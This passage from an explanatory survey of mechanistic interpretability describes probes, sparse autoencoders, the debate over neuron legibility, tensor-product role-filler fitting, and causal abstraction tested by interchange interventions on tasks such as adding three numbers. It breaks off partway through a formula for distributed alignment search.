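# From learned representations to explicit models of a task, and how people can test and constrain what a network has learned

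## What does it mean to map a learned representation onto a model of the task?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers rather than on instructions that a person wrote. Engineers choose the network's design and training procedure, and training sets the numbers. The finished network may translate, recognise faces or do sums very well without anyone having written down how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand. They repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has the machine code but not the source code.

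A learned representation consists of the lists of numbers that a network produces as it works. A structured task model is an explicit description of how the task can be solved, with named parts and rules. Mapping the representation onto the model means linking groups of those numbers to the named parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say an explanation should give both the algorithm (the "what") and the place in the network that carries out each step of it (the "where").

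### Layers, activations and training

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the resulting list. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

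A representation is the way activations encode information about the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, and a concept is a feature that people have a name for. Features rarely correspond to single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that one neuron often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and its strength rises and falls with the feature.

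Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers for each token's position. These lists make up the residual stream, a channel that runs through the whole network. Every layer has two components that draw on the stream. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Each component adds its output to what is already there. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

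h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ enters the next layer. The stream at any depth is thus the original encoding of the tokens plus the sum of everything that the components have added so far, which lets researchers examine the contributions one by one.

Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of a large model into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, to give it a broad base. Post-training then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower dataset, such as radiological images, while reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. At every stage,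 developers specify the data and the measure of error, but not the network's intermediate steps. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not know what those steps are.

### Kinds of structured task model

Researchers have used several formats for the explicit side of the mapping.

| Format | Parts | Example |
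|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Variables, with arrows to the variables that depend on them | x and y determine a subtotal; the subtotal and z determine the total |
| Finite automaton | States, and a rule for moving between them at each input symbol | Two states that swap at every 1 and hold at every 0, to track whether the number of 1s is odd |
| Program | Instructions in a formal language | Count each symbol in a string and output the most frequent |
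| Equation | Quantities and operations on them | Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r² |
| Role-filler structure | Positions, and the items that occupy them | "Cats chase dogs": subject = cats, verb = chase, object = dogs |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a causal graph as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes hold the inputs, some hold the outputs, and the inner ones hold intermediate values. Running the graph means computing each node once the nodes that feed it have their values. Unlike a flow chart, the graph also determines what would happen if someone forced an inner node to take a value it would not normally have.

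The automaton in the table comes from van Rossem and Saxe (2025), *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. It needs only two states for the odd-or-even task, however long the sequence is. They study recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an activation forward between steps. Researchers have extracted automata from such networks for more than three decades. Van Rossem and Saxe want an automaton because the weights are a complete but poor description of the network, with a lot of redundancy. For example, reordering the neurons leaves the computation unchanged. The geometry of the activations shows how the network arranges its data, but it gives little direct information about the operations on that data.

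Researchers who study transformers usually write these programs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's own. A "select" operation scores how much each position in the input should count for each other position, "aggregate" averages information across positions using those scores, and element-wise operations apply a function at each position separately. The program for the most frequent symbol needs little more than one aggregation over the whole string to compute each symbol's share and one element-wise step to pick the largest. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a program with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supports some behaviour. A circuit usually applies to inputs of a particular length and template, whereas a single program covers every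 length.

Physicists can combine a formula with existing theory and pass it on to colleagues, but they can't do the same with the thousands, millions or billions of weights in a network, as *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) points out. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a symbolic rule is more informative than a list of the inputs that matter most, but harder to find. One way to look for such a rule is symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data.

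Role-filler structures represent how parts are arranged. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same encoding. Pairing each filler (the word) with a role (its position) distinguishes the two sentences, just as it distinguishes 3/7 from 7/3.

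These formats commit their users to different claims. The equation total = x + y + z gives the right answer without specifying the order of the steps. A causal graph or a program names the intermediate values. A role-filler structure describes how a network might lay out information, but not what the network then does with it.

### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduced an example small enough to show the whole problem. A network receives three whole numbers x, y and z and returns their sum. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the example into an experiment. They took GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. How does it do it? Two of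 the candidates are:

- (x + y) + z: compute P = x + y, then output P + z
- x + (y + z): compute P = y + z, then output x + P

Given 1, 2 and 3, both models output 6, but P is 3 under (x + y) + z and 5 under x + (y + z). The models agree on all 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the network's output on every input would not show which model it follows. Training error can't distinguish them either, because it depends only on the final answer. The network might also add x and z first, or compute the total in one step. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms fit any input-output task, because one can always insert useless steps, such as adding 7 and then subtracting it.

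GPT-2's architecture gives only a weak hint about which numbers the network adds first. Its attention looks only backwards along the text, so when the network processes y, it has access to x but not yet to z. That makes x + y the easier subtotal to form early. But once the network reaches z, it has access to all three numbers and could add them in any order. The rival models differ in how each would respond if someone altered P partway through the computation, and researchers' tests rely on that difference.

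If we say that the network follows (x + y) + z, we are claiming that some part of its activations plays the role of P, the value of x + y. An alignment map makes this claim exact. It is a function that takes the activations at a chosen place in the network and returns a value of the variable. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) With inputs from 1 to 10, x + y can take 19 values, from 2 to 20, so a map for P has to sort the activations into 19 classes. Méloux and colleagues require that every value of the variable correspond to at least some activations. They also want the map to be consistent, which means that translating the activations and then applying the algorithm's next step must give the same result as running the network's next step and then translating. For example, if the activations for x and y translate to 1 and 2, the algorithm's next step gives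 3, so the activations after the network's next step must also translate to 3.

P could be a pattern spread across many of the numbers a layer outputs. GPT-2 small keeps 768 numbers for each token, so for a six-token prompt such as "1+2+3=", each layer outputs 4,608 numbers.

### Observing and intervening

Evidence for an alignment map comes from observation or from intervention. In observation, researchers record activations as the network runs, without changing anything, and look for regularities. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If a probe can recover x + y from layer 6, that information is available there.

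Finding a quantity with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Suppose that a layer stores x and y separately, each as the strength of its own direction, and never adds them. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, will still return x + y, because the probe can do the addition itself. Geiger and colleagues show the same problem in a small network they designed so that a probe finds information that has no causal effect on the output.

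Intervening means changing an activation while the network runs and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered state. The researcher may delete a component's contribution, add a direction, or overwrite one pattern with another. If the output changes as the task model predicts, the activation plays a causal role rather than merely correlating with the variable. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Geiger and colleagues describe them as closed and controlled systems in which researchers can measure and manipulate every internal quantity, which is seldom possible in a brain or an economy.

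Complete access to a network does not replace a model of the task, though. Anyone can step through a network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time, but a post from the Stanford AI Lab argues that this does not answer the questions people ask about these systems, such as whether a model copes with a certain kind of input or treats all groups fairly. Observation with probes is still useful despite their weakness, because an intervention needs a target. Barez and colleagues count a probe as part of a causal analysis once researchers use the direction it has found to alter the network and observe the effect.

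### Two directions of search

Méloux and colleagues sort the field's methods into two strategies, "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In where-then-what, researchers first isolate a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour. They judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full network, and then try to interpret its parts. With the adding network, this would mean removing components from GPT-2 small, keeping those it needs to add correctly, and asking what information the remaining components carry. Researchers don't have to guess the algorithm beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues consider this necessary because networks and people often solve the same problem differently. Interpretation is the hard part because a component that matters may still respond to several unrelated things.

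What-then-where starts from a candidate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe three stages: write down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, search for activations that could stand for its variables, and check the pairing by intervention. For the adding network, a researcher would write down (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) and search the 12 layers for activations that behave like each subtotal. The candidates often come from linguistics or cognitive science, where people have already worked out how a task might break down into parts. The resulting hypothesis is precise, but the search can only find algorithms someone has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues report that no systematic method exists for choosing which ones to try. The search is also difficult because the set of possible pairings is so large; the Stanford AI Lab post calls it astronomical and suggests using probes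 to narrow it down.

Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar but broader distinction between finding the roles of given components and finding the components that fill given roles. In their sense, a role can be a single concept, such as the presence of a dog in a picture, and doesn't have to be part of an algorithm.

### What people want from the mapping

Some of the interest in this mapping is scientific. A network that predicts protein shapes better than any tool people have designed presumably encodes something about proteins that people do not know. Barez and colleagues make the same case for chess and Go, where a trained model may arrive at solutions its developers did not anticipate. An explicit model would put that knowledge into a form that others can study, teach and reuse.

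A mapping could also help people predict failures that ordinary testing misses. Two networks can give the same answers on a test set even if one relies on features that hold up elsewhere and the other relies on shortcuts. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Such a model will keep scoring well on photographs of fishermen holding fish, but there is little reason to trust it on a fish in open water. Someone who knew which features the model relied on could predict this problem before seeing the model fail.

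Developers also want to use the mapping to constrain the network, either by removing one ability while leaving the rest intact or by stopping the network from relying on a cue that should not affect the answer. Both are easier when they know where the ability or cue is located in the network. But Barez and colleagues caution that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces, and they consider the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

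## What task structure can be read from a network's representations?

To link activations to the variables of a task model, researchers first have to find out what the activations encode. Most tools test for one property at a time, such as whether a sentence is about dogs or whether its subject is plural. It is harder to find out how a network encodes the arrangement of those properties, for example which animal chased which.

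### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs that already carry labels, records the activation for each one, and fits a small model that predicts the label from the activation. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property such as "the subject is plural", a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in a, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for plural subjects and near 0 for singular ones. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in training. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) describes probing as the common way to analyse language networks, but objects that it limits the search to concepts chosen beforehand.

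A probe's high accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information. The network may still not use it, as with the probe that did the addition itself. McCoy and colleagues add that the property a probe recovers may account for only a small part of the activation.

### Concepts as directions

Linear probes often work well, which is one reason many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the encoding of "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

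Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a fuller version of the hypothesis from the researcher Chris Olah. In this version, features combine by addition, and a stronger feature means a longer vector in the same direction. Hewitt's experiments contradict both claims. Adding a single vector to a language model's activations at four different strengths steered the model towards four different tasks. Two other vectors each steered towards a task of their own, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, the experiments don't show how often a network's ordinary features behave this way. But they do show that researchers can't assume doubling a vector doubles its effect.

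A concept may also need more than one direction. For example, some networks arrange the months in a circle, which takes two directions. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, treats this as a minor complication because most existing methods could be adapted to features with several dimensions. But if features did not add and scale, the field would have to go "back to the drawing board".

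### Sparse autoencoders

When a network has more features to encode than a layer has numbers, it can give them directions that overlap somewhat, since they can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition. For example, a layer with two numbers can encode three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at the same time. In high-dimensional spaces, the overlaps can be far smaller and the number of features far larger.

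A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a second network that takes an activation a and computes a longer list z of feature strengths, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature in the SAE's dictionary, which may have many times more entries than a has numbers. In its standard form, training minimises the loss

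L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ balances the two terms. Training needs no labels. People name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. A newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation directly in words.

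A low loss means that the SAE can rebuild activations from a few features at a time, but it does not guarantee that the network computes with those features. The results also depend on choices such as λ and dictionary size. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and using concepts to steer models.

### Are neurons already legible?

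One argument for SAEs is that single neurons are a poor place to look for features. Transformer Circuits Thread (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seemed to match clean features only rarely. A later Transformer Circuits Thread article described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them.

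Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. The paper explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones.

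For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures make sense given how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as a single function.

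Other researchers had already found support for neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

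Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which explains why it is active for such different questions. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

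According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

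inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This leaves open whether each neuron has a describable function, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure. But even if every neuron were legible, an account of a single prediction by the largest model could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

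Part of the disagreement arises because the claims concern different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons inside the MLPs. The stream has much more to hold because all the layers share it. In GPT-2 small, the 12 layers share a stream of 768 numbers per token, while each layer has 3,072 MLP neurons of its own. Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons, so it gives little reason to expect individual numbers in the stream to be interpretable too.

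### Why word order is a problem

A plain sum of concepts leaves out their arrangement, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties each item to its position.

Good scores on a language task do not prove that a network has solved it. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers. InferSent got 84.84% of the standard test right when deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new pairs of sentences in which the answer depends on word order. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" implies "The man is less cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is less cheerful than the man", although the last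 two sentences contain the same words. A system that ignores word order can get at most half of such pairs right. InferSent scored between 45% and 50.4% on the three types of pair.

InferSent made systematic errors, treating sentence pairs with the same words as implications and pairs that differed by "not" or by "more" and "less" as contradictions. These shortcuts worked on the training data, where 61.2% of the pairs containing words of opposite meaning were contradictions, compared with a third of pairs overall. When Dasgupta and colleagues mixed about 40,000 pairs of comparison sentences into the training data, a newly trained InferSent got over 99% of new comparisons right and kept its score on the original test. The architecture could therefore encode the relations, but the original data contained little that required it to do so.

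### Fillers and roles

McCoy and colleagues ask how networks that do handle order encode it. Their hypothesis uses tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of numbers for that pairing. Adding the tables for all the pairings and applying a linear transformation gives the full encoding:

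E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the formula with pairs of letters. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be first = [1, 0] and second = [0, 1]. Then:

- CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]
- AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

The two orders now have different encodings. Without W and b, the letters can be read directly from the numbers, but a network's encoding need not be so simple. If W turns [x, y] into [2x + y, −x + y] and b = [1, 0], CA becomes [8, −2] and AC becomes [6, 2]. The letters are no longer obvious from the numbers, but each letter in each place still adds a fixed part to the encoding. Subtracting the part for "C in first place", [6, −3], from CA and adding the part for "B in first place", [4, −2], gives [6, −1], which is the formula's encoding of BA.

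### Fitting the formula to a network

DISCOVER is a method for testing the hypothesis. A researcher first chooses a role scheme, which is a guess about what positions the network distinguishes. Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that minimize the mean squared error between the formula's output and the network's encodings. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's encoding of a new input with the formula's version and runs the rest of the network. Approximation accuracy is the share of new inputs for which the whole output is still correct.

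The first test used recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into one vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, which all learned the task perfectly, and tried five role schemes on them.

| Role scheme | Role of Z in Q M Z C | Fit to the reversing networks |
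|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Third | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Second from last | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Two letters before it, one after | At least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighbours | Between M and C | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | Present | Very poor |

The failures show that the formula cannot fit just anything. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional one, even though it has 729 roles rather than 21 and therefore many more adjustable numbers. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles but gave very different results, and the difference makes sense for a network that has to start from the end of the list. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the input order is irrelevant, the bag-of-words scheme fitted reasonably well.

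The bidirectional scheme's average accuracy never fell below 97.3% across copying, reversing and interleaving in four architectures, but a good fit does not show which scheme a network uses. The bidirectional scheme contains both one-way schemes, so it would also fit a network that counted only from the right.

### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the activation at the final full stop could serve as one, since it is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. For each of seven models (Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b), they trained a separate decoder to recover the sentence from that activation, then gave the decoder DISCOVER's version of the activation instead.

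For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order did consistently better than roles based on grammar. Surprisingly, at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder recovered 96% of complex sentences from DISCOVER's imitations of the model's activations, but only 71% from the real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the formula removes noise because it follows the role-filler pattern exactly, whereas the model follows it only approximately.

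Because the researchers had trained the decoder, these results could not show that the language models use the structure. In the next test, GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced the answers instead. The test covered arithmetic, logic (syllogisms), computer code (predicting a program's output) and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question). McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input with the formula's output, at every token and in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

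The scheme that achieved this used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and assumed that each token's activation also encodes the tokens before it. Schemes that used general word-order roles, or assumed that each activation encodes only its own token, did worse. The best description of the activations is therefore in terms of parts of the task, much like a structured task model.

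### Moving an adjective

If the pairings are real components of the activations, changing one should change the output in a predictable way. In "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for "clever" as subject adjective and add the vector for "clever" as object adjective, wherever the fitted equation implies the activations should differ. GPT-OSS then responds as if the input had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". They compute this edit from the equation instead of copying an activation from a run on another sentence, as an interchange intervention would.

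In the present-tense task, moving adjectives from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues read the remaining failures as a sign that the network is only approximately symbolic, but imperfectly fitted vectors or a slightly wrong role scheme could also cause them.

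Editing a word's own activation was usually almost enough to change which word was present. Moving a word to a new position also required editing the activations of other tokens, so information about structure seems to be more spread out across tokens than information about words.

### Pairings the formula has not met

The edits are also consistent with a network that has unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and no general method of combining words and positions. DISCOVER could fit such a network by learning each pairing separately. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting the formula. For instance, the fitting data included C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The formula could predict the missing encoding only if the network combined letters and positions in a regular way.

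The baseline for DISCOVER was strict. It was a method that knew which n letters were left over but placed them in the n empty positions at random, so it would be right once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three letters. DISCOVER did clearly better than this for nearly all the letter networks, all seven language models, and every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

This regularity is hard to reconcile with how networks often behave. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may produce orderly encodings only for the combinations in the training data. The pairings withheld from DISCOVER were in the training data of the networks it described.

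## How is a proposed task model tested against the network?

McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS to test a description of how the model lays out a problem. A description of the steps by which a network reaches its answer needs a different test, because researchers have to check what each intermediate value does. Causal abstraction makes that test precise. This relation holds between a network and a simple causal graph when matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

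### Intervening and translating

The theory treats the network as a causal graph too. Every number a layer computes is a node, and the weights determine how it depends on earlier nodes. This detailed graph is L, for low-level, and the task model is H, for high-level. For the three-number task, H might be (x + y) + z, with the subtotal P as its one inner variable.

The alignment map, τ, translates activations in L into values of the variables in H. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such map combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's numbers, merging others into one variable, and treating different activations as the same value. For example, the map for P might ignore most of a layer's numbers and group the states of the rest by the subtotal they represent.

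H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input u and every intervention i that has a counterpart in H,

τ(L_i(u)) = H_τ(i)(τ(u))

On the left, someone intervenes on the network while it processes u and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention first and then run the task model. The two results must match. Suppose someone sets the numbers aligned with P to values that translate to 9 while the network processes 1, 3 and 5. The task model then gives 9 + 5 = 14, so the network must also output 14, even though 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

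Nobody knows beforehand which activations represent 9, and setting activations to arbitrary values could put the network in a state that no input produces. An interchange intervention avoids both problems by copying the activation from a run on another input. Pîslar and colleagues note that the other input and the task model together determine what the copied activation should represent.

### A swap with actual numbers

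A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example of a swap on the three-number task. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. A researcher runs the network on the source and records the activation at the place that might hold x + y. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activation there with the recorded one, and runs the remaining layers.

The same swap in the task model (x + y) + z replaces P = 4 with P = 9, so the output changes from 9 to 14. In the rival model x + (y + z), P changes from 8 to 11 and the output is 12. The other possibilities give different answers again:

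| What the place holds | Value copied from 4, 5, 6 | Output for 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| y + z | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| x + z | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | 9 |

If the network outputs 14, the result supports the claim that this place holds x + y. If it outputs 12, the claim is false, but that doesn't establish that the place holds y + z, because a place that held x alone would also lead to 12 (4 + 3 + 5). Distinguishing y + z from x alone requires swaps with other numbers. Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish x + y from y + z. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the pair Geiger and colleagues used as their illustration in 2021, both subtotals lead to 12.

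Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network answers as the task model predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [L_swap(b, s) = H_swap(b, s)]

N is the number of pairs, b is the base, s is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs, which give a million ordered pairs.

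IIA turns an all-or-nothing relation into a graded one, called approximate abstraction. The theory also allows other measures. Researchers can score the distance between the network's answer and the task model's, so that 13 instead of 14 counts as a near miss, or report the worst case instead of the average. Any measure needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, for example, many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a place in the network with no effect on the answer may still score 50% or more.

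A high IIA supports the task model only on the pairs tested, as *PLOT* (2026) points out. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), the task model and the network can differ in their inner variables even when the score is perfect, because IIA compares final outputs. Later proofs and experiments have shown other ways IIA can mislead.

### BERT and the logic of sentences

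Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied interchange interventions to natural language inference. Their dataset consists of artificial sentence pairs full of quantifiers, negations and adjectives. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They compared BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large body of text, with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained from scratch. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on the hard test set BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. One explanation for the gap was that BERT had learned something like the logic behind the labels.

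That logic is structured as a tree, which compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and then combines these comparisons into a verdict on the whole pair. Geiger and colleagues wrote 13 simplified task models, each with a single comparison as its inner variable, and tested each one at dozens of places in BERT. At every place, they ran swaps between 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly.

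Instead of IIA, they reported the size of the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions. At least one of those swaps had to change the answer, so that a location with no effect could not pass. The best result was for the task model that compares the two object noun phrases, such as "bread" and "fresh bread". It held on 383 of the 1,000 examples in BERT's fourth layer. In the LSTM it held on 7, and none of the 13 task models held on more than 25.

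The 38.3% is a much harsher measure than the share of successful swaps, since one failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same set. BERT's scores for the other 12 comparisons were only 5.5% to 21.4%, but a variant of the best model with an extra word in the comparison reached 37.2%. There is good evidence that BERT computed part of the tree on some inputs, but weaker evidence about which part. Probes found the relation between the noun phrases at nearly every place that Geiger and colleagues examined, whereas the swaps picked out only a few.

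### Why neurons can be the wrong units

The 2021 study swapped a token's whole activation at a given layer. But a variable may take up only part of an activation, along directions that cut across many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, constructed a tiny network that illustrates the problem. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

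h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It always answers correctly. The obvious task model has one variable for p and another for q, but neither neuron plays the role of p. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Copying the value of p should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the answer stays "false" either way.

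Yet the network does keep p separate from q. The weighted sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p for every input, apart from rounding. Changing that sum from 0 to 1, and nothing else, moves the activation from [−0.34, 0.94] to [0.60, 1.28]. The new values add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". A search over single neurons would have led to the false conclusion that the network does not follow the task model.

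### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. Let h_o be the original activation, from the base input, and h_c the counterfactual activation, from the source. DAS learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

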